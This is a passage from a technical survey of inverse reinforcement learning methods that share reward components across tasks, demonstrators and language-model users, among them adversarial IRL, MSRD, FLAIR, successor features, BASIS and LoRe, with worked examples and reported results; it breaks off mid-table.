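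Each mistake shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion, and a small region around θ* always survives, so the mistakes must run out. With d weights between −1 and 1, and features scaled so that their absolute values add up to at most 1, the learner makes at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

mistakes, or O(d² log(d/ε)), however many tasks arrive and in whatever order. For 3 weights and ε = 0.1 this is about 100 mistakes, and for the 71 features of the highway simulation it is almost 60,000. These are worst-case limits, and a real sequence of tasks could cause far fewer mistakes. But Amin and colleagues also prove that some sequences force any learner to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. In those sequences, each task tests a single weight, and R makes the learner's decision close to a coin toss. The number of mistakes therefore has to grow with the number of weights, although perhaps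 not with its square.

A learner that makes few mistakes may still have learned little about θ*. If the same task keeps arriving, the learner copies the first demonstration and makes no more mistakes, but it learns nothing more about θ*. The ellipsoid method also needs a person who notices every serious mistake.

In a more realistic version, the person shows a single trajectory from the state where the learner went wrong, since a trajectory from the beginning of the task might never reach that state. One trajectory is a noisy sample of what the person would do, so the learner waits for a batch of mistakes before it cuts the ellipsoid, and the limit on the number of mistakes grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

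The paper contains no experiments, and its results depend on knowing R exactly. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, consider it unrealistic for most applications to know both each task's reward and its weight relative to the person's own reward. They note that a later variant, Observational Repeated IRL, learns the relative weight but still needs the task reward. Their method, Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD), builds on adversarial IRL, a way of learning rewards for robots, and learns both parts of the reward.

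### Adversarial IRL

Maximum entropy IRL solves the decision problem again after every change to the reward, which is too slow for a robot with continuous movements and a neural network as its reward function. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train the reward and a policy together. A classifier, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy:

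D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here f is the learned reward, π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes the action, and D is the discriminator's output. The policy receives a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. Suppose exp(f) is 0.6 for some action and the policy takes it 20% of the time. Then D is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1, so training makes the action more frequent. When the policy takes the action 60% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero. Training alternates between improving the discriminator on fresh samples and improving the policy.

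The f that results from perfect training equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities. It describes what to do in the training environment and may be useless in another. Fu and colleagues therefore give f a structure:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms are the bonuses and penalties that cancel along a path, the main ambiguity in IRL described earlier. Because h can absorb them, g can recover the reward itself. If the true reward depends only on the state, and the dynamics are deterministic and meet a further technical condition, g equals the true reward up to a constant.

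In larger problems, adversarial training can still produce a poor reward alongside a good policy. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, using the same split as Repeated IRL. Their simulated robot arm had a known reward for each task, such as closing a drawer, and an unknown "common-sense" reward shared by all tasks. In one version, the common-sense reward was for keeping a point on the arm moving at a target speed. When they learned this reward from a single task, the policy trained alongside it learned the right speed, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even on the same task with the same target.

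In a broader experiment, new policies trained on rewards learned from one kind of task reached 82% to 93% of the target speed on that kind of task, but only 20% to 50% on four other kinds. Glazer and colleagues report that training on a wide variety of tasks at once produces a reward that transfers. They attribute this to the discriminator being shared by many tasks, which prevents it from relying on clues specific to one of them.

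*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) also shares a discriminator across related tasks, so that it can recognise expert behaviour in a new task with only a few demonstrations. A second reward component measures how far a state is from expert behaviour and guides the policy back when it strays.

### MSRD: one task, several strategies

Repeated IRL keeps the person fixed and varies the task, whereas MSRD keeps the task fixed and varies the strategy. Table tennis players all want to return the ball, but some prefer topspin and others a slice. MSRD models the reward behind strategy i as

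Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢ Sᵢ

where R₀ is the *task reward* that all strategies share, Sᵢ is the *strategy reward* and αᵢ is a weight that the researcher sets. Each of these rewards has its own neural network. The researcher must also label every demonstration with its strategy.

The discriminator for strategy i uses Rᵢ as its f, and each strategy has its own policy πᵢ. Training the reward networks maximises

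Σᵢ { E_demo[log Dᵢ] + E_πᵢ[log(1 − Dᵢ)] − αᵢ E[|Sᵢ|] }

The first two terms are the usual adversarial objective, averaged over the demonstrations and over the policy's steps. The third penalizes the size of the strategy's contribution to the reward.

This penalty moves shared reward into the task network. Suppose three strategies need total rewards of 10, 10 and 13 in some state, and their policies visit that state equally often. If the task network outputs 0, the strategy networks must output the full totals, and the penalty is 33. If the task network outputs 10, the strategy networks add only 0, 0 and 3, and the penalty falls to 3. With the penalty on absolute size, as written, the task reward that minimizes it is always the median of the strategies' total rewards.

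The example also shows two weaknesses. A habit that most strategies share ends up in the task reward even if it has nothing to do with the task. With only two strategies, say with total rewards of 2 and 4, any task reward between 2 and 4 gives the same penalty, so the penalty alone does not determine the split.

Chen and colleagues first considered giving each strategy a complete reward network and penalising its distance from the task network. They expected this to be inefficient, because the task network is untrained at first and keeping the other networks close to it would slow their learning. When each strategy's reward is instead the sum of a shared task reward and a strategy-specific one, every strategy's demonstrations train the task network directly from the start.

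### What the MSRD experiments found

They tested MSRD on two simulated control problems with known rewards. One was a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, with 20 strategies, and the other was a one-legged robot with two strategies, hopping and crawling. They compared the learned task reward with the true one on a separate set of trajectories that varied in quality.

| Correlation with the true reward | MSRD | Adversarial IRL |
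|---|---|---|
| Task reward, pendulum | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Task reward, hopper | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Strategy rewards, pendulum (average of 20) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Strategy reward, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Strategy reward, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

For the pendulum, the task reward peaked when the pole was nearly upright, and individual strategy rewards favoured leaning left or right. Adversarial IRL, which learned a single task reward from all the demonstrations, mixed some strategies' preferences into it. MSRD's advantage on strategy rewards is less certain. It was just significant for the pendulum (p = 0.043, one-sided test), and the hopper had too few strategies for a test. The demonstrations were also generated using a task reward plus a strategy bonus, which is exactly the form MSRD assumes.

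In a physical test, 10 students guided a robot arm by hand through push, slice and topspin strokes. After 30 minutes of training per strategy, the robot returned 83% of the balls, and 90% with its best stroke, topspin. There was no true reward to compare with the learned task reward, so Chen and colleagues altered the recorded trajectories to make it look as if the ball had not been returned. The average task reward fell from 1.476 to 1.284, which suggests that the learned reward had captured something about a successful return. They did not train adversarial IRL on the robot, so this test shows that MSRD works on human data but not that separating the rewards helped.

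### FLAIR: demonstrators who arrive one at a time

MSRD needs all its demonstrations at once, and a label for each. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022), by several of the same researchers, removes both requirements. Its system, FLAIR, is designed for robots that meet one user after another. FLAIR keeps a growing set of *prototypes*, which are strategies that each have their own policy and strategy reward but share one task reward.

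When a new demonstration arrives, FLAIR first tries to reproduce it by mixing the policies it already has. In each state, every prototype proposes an action and the robot performs a weighted average of the proposals:

action = Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

A mixture of 90% topspin and 10% lob, for example, sends the ball back on a higher curve than pure topspin. FLAIR finds the weights by random search, trying up to 2,000 sets on the pendulum. It runs each mixture and measures the *KL divergence*, which grows as the states the mixture visits differ more from the demonstrator's. A harmful average, such as half "steer left" and half "steer right", which leads straight into an obstacle, would also have a high KL divergence.

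FLAIR then decides whether the demonstration needs a new strategy:

1. If the best mixture's divergence is below a set threshold, FLAIR stores the weights and trains no new policy.
2. Otherwise, it trains a new policy and strategy reward on the demonstration with adversarial IRL.
3. If the new policy matches the demonstration better than the mixture does, it becomes a prototype. If not, FLAIR keeps the mixture.

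A stricter threshold creates more prototypes, which improves accuracy but increases computing time. The researchers tuned the threshold separately for each problem.

After each demonstration, FLAIR updates the rewards with MSRD's objective and an additional one, *between-class discrimination*. MSRD's objective keeps the strategy rewards small but does nothing to make them distinct, so between-class discrimination uses the mixture weights to separate them. If a demonstration has weight w on a strategy, that strategy's reward should make the demonstration w times as probable as the strategy's own pure demonstration. Under the maximum entropy formula, a demonstration with a weight of 0.3 should therefore score about 1.2 points lower than the pure one, because log 0.3 is about -1.2. A weight of zero pushes the score as low as possible. The rule is a reasonable modelling choice, but a 30% share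 in an average of actions need not correspond to 30% of the probability.

### FLAIR on three control tasks

The main experiments used the pendulum, Lunar Lander (a spacecraft that has to land) and Bipedal Walker (a two-legged walking robot). Each task had ten simulated demonstrations in different styles. On average, FLAIR kept 6.3 prototypes for the pendulum, 5.3 for Lunar Lander and 3.3 for Bipedal Walker. Adversarial IRL and MSRD had the same number of practice episodes as FLAIR.

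| Measure | Method | Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on the true task (higher is better) | Adversarial IRL | −172.7 | −7,418 | −30,637 |
| | MSRD | −166.4 | −9,895 | −74,166 |
| | FLAIR | −38.5 | −6,347 | −7,064 |
| Divergence from the demonstration (lower is better) | Adversarial IRL | 4.08 | 72.0 | 13.0 |
| | MSRD | 7.67 | 70.9 | 32.6 |
| | FLAIR | 4.01 | 67.2 | 12.1 |
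| Log-likelihood of the demonstration, in thousands (higher is better) | Adversarial IRL | −29.2 | −14.8 | −48.2 |
| | MSRD | −40.9 | −11.1 | −88.6 |
| | FLAIR | −6.5 | −14.6 | −59.4 |

FLAIR's policies performed the task better than those of MSRD and adversarial IRL in all three problems. The evidence that they also matched each demonstrator's style better is weaker. FLAIR had lower divergence than adversarial IRL, which trains a separate policy for each demonstration, but the difference was significant only in Lunar Lander. By log-likelihood, MSRD did best in Lunar Lander and adversarial IRL did best in Bipedal Walker.

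FLAIR's search over mixtures also needed 77% fewer episodes than adversarial IRL and 79% fewer than MSRD to model a demonstration equally well. These figures exclude three of adversarial IRL's ten policies and four of MSRD's, which did not match FLAIR within 10,000 episodes, so the real gap is larger.

To test a longer sequence, the researchers created 100 demonstrations for each problem from five policies and 95 random mixtures of them. FLAIR kept 17 prototypes for the pendulum, 10 for Lunar Lander and 6 for Bipedal Walker, which is far fewer than 100 but more than the five original policies. Returns were at least as good as with ten demonstrations. The test favours FLAIR, though, because almost all the demonstrations were mixtures, the case it handles best. Demonstrations from a hundred real people might need many more prototypes.

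### The table-tennis study

In the study with people, one participant taught a robot arm four strokes: push, slice, topspin and lob. Then 28 others each demonstrated their preferred stroke five times. The researchers prepared 20 mixtures of the four stroke policies and picked the closest match and the furthest for each person. They also trained a new policy from scratch on that person's demonstrations, limited to 20 episodes. The participants later came back, watched the robot play all three in random order and rated them on a questionnaire.

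| Policy | Task score (16 to 80) | Style score (24 to 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Furthest mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |

People clearly preferred the closest mixture to the furthest, so choosing the weights for each person matters. The closest mixture's advantage in style over the policy trained from scratch is less certain, because the reported p-value of 0.032 matches a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Several participants called the policies trained from scratch jerky or noisy, which may have lowered those policies' scores for both task and style.

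### How much of the gain comes from rewards

The table-tennis study used no learned reward. The researchers trained the four stroke policies by imitating the recorded movements and correcting the robot when it drifted from them. Adversarial IRL with 20 episodes per person produced no usable policy. The study is therefore evidence only for reusing policies. The savings in episodes on the control tasks also come from mixing policies. When FLAIR models a user as a mixture, it gives that user a set of policy weights but no reward function of their own, so it has no individual reward to replan from if the user's circumstances change.

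The clearest evidence for sharing rewards is the correlation between the learned reward and the true task reward. Adversarial IRL, which fitted one reward to all the demonstrations, reached 0.502 in Lunar Lander, compared with 0.586 for MSRD and 0.614 for FLAIR. In Bipedal Walker the correlations were 0.281, 0.401 and 0.582, respectively. Separating the strategies from the task therefore improved the estimate of the task reward, most of all with FLAIR.

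Between-class discrimination did not contribute to that improvement. It improved the personal part of the reward and left the common part as it was. Without it, the correlation on the pendulum was practically the same (0.954, compared with 0.953 with it), but the average return fell from −38.5 to −129.6 and the strategy rewards no longer distinguished the strategies.

Neither paper reports testing the finished task reward by training a new policy on it from scratch, as Glazer and colleagues did. A high correlation makes it more likely that such a policy would succeed but does not guarantee it.

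### Two limits

Chen and colleagues note that FLAIR depends on the first demonstrations, which can bias the task reward and leave the prototypes too similar to one another. Mixture weights cannot be negative, so if the first two users both play strokes between a topspin and a slice, no mixture of them will produce a pure topspin. FLAIR can add the topspin as a new prototype later, but it doesn't remodel the earlier users with the improved set. Chen and colleagues suggest training on a representative set of demonstrations before deployment, or revising old mixtures when new prototypes are added, much as ELIRL updates old coefficients.

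The other limit is possible forgetting. In adversarial training the reward keeps changing along with the policy, so updates for new users can damage what the networks learned from earlier ones. In the runs with 100 demonstrations, the returns held up, but the task reward's correlation with the true reward and the match to the demonstrations both got slightly worse as more demonstrations arrived. The paper suggests f-IRL, which produces a stable reward, as a possible replacement for adversarial IRL, but f-IRL is much slower because it retrains the policy repeatedly as the reward changes.

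## Reward features learned before the demonstrations

ELIRL, MSRD and FLAIR learn the shared part of the reward from demonstrations that people must supply. A robot can learn much of the same knowledge by itself by practising many tasks with known rewards in a simulator and finding which features those rewards tend to depend on. A new demonstrator's demonstrations then only have to show how much each feature matters to them. Most methods of this kind use successor features, which summarise the features a policy is expected to encounter and can be reused for any reward built from those features.

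### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the usual assumption that the reward for one step is a weighted sum of features, φ · w, where φ lists the step's features and w the weights. The *successor features* of action a in state s under a policy π are the expected discounted sum of the features from that step on:

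ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Here φ₁ belongs to the step that begins with action a, and π chooses all the later actions. The value of the action is the same sum with rewards in place of features. The weights are the same at every step, so they can be moved outside the sum:

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = ψ^π(s, a) · w

The vector ψ contains everything about the dynamics and the policy, and w contains everything about the reward. Evaluating the same policy under a new reward therefore takes one dot product per action. An agent can learn ψ as it would learn an ordinary value function, because ψ obeys the same kind of recursion:

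ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γψ^π(s′, π(s′))]

Consider again the driver behind a slower car, with only two features, closeness and speed, and γ = 0.9. Each manoeuvre takes one step. After overtaking, the driver is on an open road where every step has features (0, 3), for a discounted sum of (0, 3)/(1 − 0.9) = (0, 30). The policy π always follows the slower car, at (0, 2) per step, for a discounted sum of (0, 20). Under π, overtaking has successor features (1, 4) + 0.9 × (0, 30) = (1, 31), and tailgating for one step before going back to following has (1, 3) + 0.9 × (0, 20) = (1, 21).

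| Manoeuvre | Successor features (closeness, speed) | Value for weights (−2, 1) | Value for weights (−12, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | (0, 20) | 20 | 20 |
| Tailgate once | (1, 21) | 19 | 9 |
| Overtake | (1, 31) | 29 | 19 |

The same three vectors give the values for both drivers. The first should overtake, and the second, who is very nervous about other cars, should follow.

However, these values are correct only if a driver who is still behind the slower car keeps following it. The first driver would instead overtake after one step, so following is worth 2 + 0.9 × 29 = 28.1 to them, and tailgating 27.1. Under the softmax rule with c = 1, this driver overtakes 64% of the time, follows 26% and tailgates 10%. A learner that fitted those frequencies using the successor features in the table would infer weights of about (−1.2, 0.2), which means that the driver minds closeness six times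 as much as they like speed. The true ratio is two. A learner therefore has to adapt ψ as well as w to each new demonstrator.

An agent that has stored several policies can also combine them. In each state it calculates ψ · w for every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues call this *generalised policy improvement*. They prove that the combined policy's value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of any stored policy, where ε is the largest error in the estimated values. With γ = 0.9, this bound is 20ε.

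### Learning the features from other agents

Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, turn successor features into an IRL method. The learner watches many agents act in one environment and knows which agent produced each trajectory, but not what any of them wanted. All agents share the features φ, and each agent k has its own successor features ψᵏ and weights wᵏ. Training alternates between two steps:

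1. Adjust ψᵏ and wᵏ so that a softmax over ψᵏ · wᵏ predicts the actions agent k took.
2. Adjust φ and ψᵏ so that φ(s, a) matches ψᵏ(s, a) − γψᵏ(s′, a′).

The usual calculation finds ψ from φ. The second step finds φ from ψ, so Filos and colleagues call the method *inverse temporal difference learning*. In the example, the successor features of overtaking minus 0.9 times those of the open road are (1, 31) − (0, 27) = (1, 4), which are the features of overtaking. The method needs no simulator and never solves a decision problem from scratch. The inferred reward of agent k is φ · wᵏ, and Filos and colleagues prove that it differs from the true reward only by bonuses and penalties that cancel along a path.

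To test the inferred rewards, they trained new agents on them and scored the agents so that 1.0 matches an agent trained on the true reward. Their method scored 0.92 on a simulated roundabout, where GAIL, an adversarial method, scored 0.77. On a grid with coloured coins, their method scored 0.77 and GAIL scored 0.73. Three of the features learned in the grid responded to red, green and yellow coins. Their method scored only 0.35 on FruitBot, a video game that the agent sees as images, about the same as directly copying the demonstrators' actions (0.37). All scores are averages of three runs.

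PsiPhi-Learning also trains the same φ on rewards the learner receives during its own practice. On the roundabout, this raised its accuracy at predicting other drivers' held-out actions to about 95%, compared with a little over 80% for both copying the actions directly and inverse temporal difference learning without the practice. An agent's own experience can therefore improve its model of what others want.

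In the coin grid, the learner adapted fully to four new combinations of preferences after one episode, while an imitation method called SQIL needed 100. These transfer results are impressive, but they don't test whether the learner can infer a demonstrator's preferences, because it observed the new rewards during that episode and found w by least squares.

### BASIS: learning the features by practice

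Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, learn φ entirely from practice. Their method, BASIS, first trains an agent by reinforcement learning on several tasks that have the same states and dynamics but different rewards. One neural network outputs φ and ψ, and each task has its own w. Three losses train them:

- The *reward loss* makes φ · w match the reward the agent received.
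- The *value loss* makes ψ · w a correct estimate of future reward, which gives the agent a policy for each task.
- The *consistency loss* makes ψ the discounted sum of φ. It changes ψ but leaves φ alone, which makes training more stable.

Then a demonstrator performs a task that was not among the practised ones. The consistency loss still applies, but the demonstrator's rewards are unknown, so a new loss replaces the other two. This new loss adjusts ψ and w so that a softmax over ψ · w predicts the demonstrator's actions.

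| Quantity | During practice | When inferring a demonstrator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Features φ | learned from observed rewards | fixed |
| Successor features ψ | learned for all tasks together | start at the practised values, then change |
| Weights w | one vector per task | start at the average of the practised vectors, then change |

Starting w at the average is like using the group mean in a hierarchical prior, except that nothing pulls w back towards the average later. If the demonstrator behaves much like the practised policies, ψ needs only small changes and learning mostly adjusts w.

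Learning reward features first still leaves more to learn from the demonstrations than "only a few weights." In these experiments, the vector w has 64 entries, and the learner must also use the demonstrations to fit ψ, a neural network. The learner could even reproduce a demonstrator's actions by changing ψ alone, and only the consistency loss discourages that.

### How well BASIS infers rewards

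Abdulhai and colleagues used three simulated environments. In Fruit-Picking, a grid world, the agent practised collecting red, orange and green fruit as three separate tasks. The demonstrator then collected 80% red fruit, 20% orange and no green. In Highway, ten practice tasks rewarded different speeds, lanes and distances from the car ahead, and the demonstrator combined these rewards in a new way. Roundabout used similar rewards for merging.

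The competing methods were IQ-Learn, an imitation method that can also recover a reward; inverse Q-learning (a recent IRL method); and a version of BASIS pretrained on other IRL problems instead of tasks with known rewards. BASIS had the lowest value difference in all three environments and outperformed the best competitor with about a third of the demonstrations. In Highway, it stayed in the demonstrator's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn.

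The paper's abstract claims accurate inference from fewer than 100 trajectories. The evidence for this is the error in predicted rewards. In Fruit-Picking, BASIS had its lowest error after 100 demonstrations, and that error was lower than the other methods' after 1,000. In Highway, it beat them with one demonstration. The learned policy needed far more data to approach the demonstrator's performance. In Fruit-Picking, the smallest value difference was 15, after 10,000 demonstrations, so the policy earned only about 25 compared with the demonstrator's 40.

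The reward error also favours BASIS, because Abdulhai and colleagues compared predicted and true rewards directly, without first removing the constants and cancelling bonuses that no demonstration can reveal. BASIS had received true rewards during practice, so it could learn their usual level, but the competing methods had never received any.

Two ablations, each removing one part of the method, help explain the gains. Successor features without practice matched or beat all three competitors in Fruit-Picking and Highway but did poorly in Roundabout. Practice without successor features beat two of the three competitors in Roundabout. The full method did better than either ablation. In the two easier environments, then, part of the lead over the competitors came from the successor-feature model rather than from reusing earlier tasks.

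Someone also has to choose practice tasks that resemble what demonstrators will want, which Abdulhai and colleagues name as the main limitation. In Fruit-Picking, the demonstrator's preferences were a mixture of the practised ones, so the test was similar to the practice tasks.

### Favouring demonstrators with similar goals

With a common feature space, a learner can also work out whose experience is worth reusing. In *Bayesian Experience Reuse*, the aim is to solve a new task faster with data from several demonstrators, some of whom may have wanted something quite different. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators*, train one neural network to produce features for everybody. On top of it, each demonstrator has a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a distribution over that person's weights with mean μᵢ and some uncertainty.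 The new task has its own regression, with mean μ. The method then looks for shares aᵢ, non-negative and adding up to 1, that minimise

‖μ − Σᵢ aᵢμᵢ‖² + Σᵢ aᵢ²vᵢ

where vᵢ grows with the uncertainty about demonstrator i. Suppose one demonstrator's mean weights are (1, 0), another's are (0, 1), and the new task's are (0.8, 0.2). With no uncertainty, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. If the first demonstrator's weights are uncertain, with v₁ = 0.5, the first share falls to 0.64.

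At each stage, the learner trains either on its own data or on data from a demonstrator drawn at random, with the shares as probabilities. It relies less on demonstrators over time. In a simulated supply chain with a factory and six warehouses, this method did about as well as using the single best demonstrator. In a new scenario that resembled two of the old ones, it gave those two roughly equal shares and earned substantially more than it did with some of the demonstrators alone.

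The data include the rewards that each demonstrator received, so this is not IRL. These recorded rewards make the weights comparable across people, whereas weights inferred from behaviour alone may not be.

### Practice without any tasks

Reward features can also be learned without hand-designed practice tasks. A *behavioural foundation model* explores an environment without rewards, learns features φ, and trains a policy for every possible weight vector. A user can then specify a task with a reward function or a goal. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) notes that a single demonstration can also specify the task. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) studies learners that have only an expert's demonstrations and must find the weight vector whose policy matches them.

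When the reward is known, the standard method finds the weights by least squares. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, explain what this achieves. If the features can express the reward exactly, least squares recovers it and the retrieved policy is optimal. Otherwise the policy loses at most

‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖∞

where Δr is the error in the reconstructed reward, ‖Δr‖∞ is its largest value in any state, and ΔM is the difference between the states that the retrieved and the optimal policy visit. The loss is zero if either factor is zero, so a wrong reward does no harm as long as it leads to the same behaviour.

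Least squares gives every data point equal weight, so it may badly mispredict the rewards of the best states if they are rare. Tu and colleagues start from the least-squares weights and adjust them to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of good and bad states. This improved results on 18 of 20 tasks in one set of control benchmarks and 42 of 45 in another. The adjustment makes better use of the features but cannot add any that the model never learned.

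### When a needed feature is missing

A missing feature can go unnoticed. Ana's weights for closeness, speed and the left lane are (−2, 1, 1). Following is worth 2 to her and tailgating 1. Overtaking, which scores 1 on closeness, 4 on speed and 2 on the left lane, is worth −2 + 4 + 2 = 4. Suppose the practice tasks never rewarded a lane, so the learner has features only for closeness and speed. With weights (−4, 3), following is worth 6, tailgating 5 and overtaking 8. These values differ from one another by the same amounts as Ana's, so this reward predicts her choices among the three manoeuvres perfectly, but it represents her liking for the left lane as a liking for speed.

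The mistake appears on another road. Suppose Ana can take a clear left lane at speed 2 or a clear right lane at speed 3, and the left-lane score is again 2. She values the left lane at 4 and the right lane at 3, so she picks the left lane 73% of the time. The learned reward is 6 for the left lane and 9 for the right, which gives a 95% probability that she picks the right lane.

BASIS could make the same error because φ stays fixed after practice. ψ can still change, so BASIS might copy the demonstrator's behaviour well and still infer the wrong reward. Abdulhai and colleagues found that updating φ during inference made little difference in Highway, but the demonstrator's task there came from the same family as the practice tasks, so φ probably already had the features it needed.

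Barreto and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of features can represent any reward, since the reward itself could be one of the features. The difficulty is to have that feature before the person who cares about it arrives. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express, but such guarantees weaken as the reward error grows. In the bound that Filos and colleagues prove, an error of δ in the reward at each step can cost up to

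2/(1 − γ) × (2 + 1/(1 − γ)) × δ

With γ = 0.9 this is 240δ. In the worst case, an error of 0.01 per step could therefore lower the discounted return by 2.4, where a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 10. Typical losses should be much smaller.

### Asking people for the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), a person corrects a robot arm by hand. If no weights on the known features explain the correction, the robot asks the person to teach the missing feature. The person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The robot learns the feature from these movements and adds it to the reward. In experiments with a robot arm and a simulated user study, this method needed less data and generalised better than learning a whole new reward from demonstrations.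 In the follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot also learns features one at a time before any demonstration of the full task.

The warning would not help with Ana, because the wrong features explain her choices perfectly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts from data like hers, which don't determine the weights of some features. The robot identifies these features and asks about them next, but it still needs a list of candidate features that includes the right one.

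Language models can supply such a list because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people care about. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model marks which parts of the robot's state matter for an instruction, and training then penalises the reward model for responding to the other parts. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes whole reward functions as Python code. The model compares expert and random behaviour and drafts several programs. An evolutionary search keeps the programs that best tell the two apart and returns their mistakes to the model for repair, using about 2,000 model calls per task. Agents trained on the resulting rewards roughly matched or beat adversarial IRL with 200 demonstrations on three of four simulated robots, and did worse on the fourth. Sapora and colleagues also report that, over many tasks, the programs come to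 share a library of reusable functions, which is a reward basis that a person can read.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which combines a person's words with their demonstrations. The words determine which features matter, and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights from the demonstrations. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model makes at most three edits to the feature list. It can add a feature for distance to the laptop, generalise it to all electronics, and mask a feature that no longer matters, such as distance to a bowl.

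In the experiments, adding features was not enough when an existing feature was too narrow. An earlier method that could only add features scored 0.59 in that case, compared with 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (optimal). FLEX did consistently better than the methods it was compared with, both in simulation and in a study with real people's corrections. However, FLEX generalises by guessing what people usually mean, so a user who cares about this laptop but is happy for the robot to carry coffee over an old calculator would have to say so.

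## Shared reward bases for the users of language models

Developers of language models mostly learn what people want by having them choose between two responses to the same prompt. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pools everybody's choices, fits one reward to them and trains the language model to write responses that score highly. If half the users like long answers and half like short ones, the single reward gives little weight to length, which suits neither group. Several methods published since 2025 instead build each user's reward from shared components, much as ELIRL builds each driver's.

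### From trajectories to choices

The link between rewards and choices is usually the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. This is the maximum entropy formula for a decision with two possible paths.

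A *reward model* is the function that computes r. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a score instead of the next word. The input to that layer is a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, called an *embedding*. If the embeddings are *frozen*, training doesn't change the model that produces them and fits only a small function that takes them as input. The embedding then plays the same role as the reward features x(s) in IRL, although nobody chose the features or knows what each one measures.

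Fitting a reward to choices takes much less computation than fitting one to trajectories. Each choice is over as soon as the person makes it, so there are no dynamics, and the learner doesn't have to solve a decision problem to predict behavior from a reward. With frozen embeddings and a single user, the fit is an ordinary logistic regression. The reward is also less ambiguous. In IRL, bonuses and penalties that cancel along a path leave behavior unchanged. Here there is no path, so this ambiguity reduces to one constant per prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no choice. The researcher can also decide which pairs to show, whereas a driver reveals only the preferences that matter in the situations they encounter on the road.

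However, a choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, while a 16-step recording in the highway simulation contains 16 decisions. A choice also reflects which response someone approves of and may miss what they are trying to achieve over time. For example, a student who always picks the complete solution may still want to learn to solve the problem. Finally, learning from choices only postpones the planning, since someone still has to make a language model write responses that score well under the fitted reward.

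### How LoRe builds a personal reward

*LoRe*, short for low-rank reward modelling, adapts an idea from recommender systems. Imagine a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, filled with rewards. Each user has compared only a few items, but if the table has low rank, the known choices are enough to estimate the rest. For a language model, the items are all possible responses, far too many for a table. LoRe therefore calculates the rewards from the embedding e(x, y):

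rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · A e(x, y)

The matrix A has one row for each of k shared components and turns the 4,096-number embedding into k scores. User i's weights wᵢ must be non-negative and add up to 1. In ELIRL's terms, A is the transpose of L and wᵢ is the coefficient vector, but the constraint on the weights replaces the Laplace prior.

LoRe learns A and the weights of all the training users together:

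minimise Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σ log(1 + exp(−wᵢ · A(e_chosen − e_rejected)))

The inner sum runs over the nᵢ choices of user i. As in ELIRL, the averaging gives every user equal influence on the shared components. For a new user, LoRe keeps A fixed and minimises the same loss over their k weights. It chooses the number of components by cross-validation, with candidates from 2 to 50.

With five components and 1,000 users, LoRe learns about 25,000 parameters. Variational preference learning (VPL), an earlier method that condenses a user's past choices into a vector and feeds it to the reward model, learns about 2.4 million.

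### Three users and a newcomer

Suppose LoRe has learned two components, one that rewards detail and one that rewards warmth, though real components have no names. Someone asks how to fix a dripping tap. A set of numbered instructions scores 3 on detail and 0 on warmth, and a chatty reply scores 1 on detail and 2 on warmth.

| User | Weights (detail, warmth) | Reward of instructions | Reward of chatty reply | Probability of preferring instructions |
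|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | (0.8, 0.2) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 77% |
| Noor | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Omar | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 23% |

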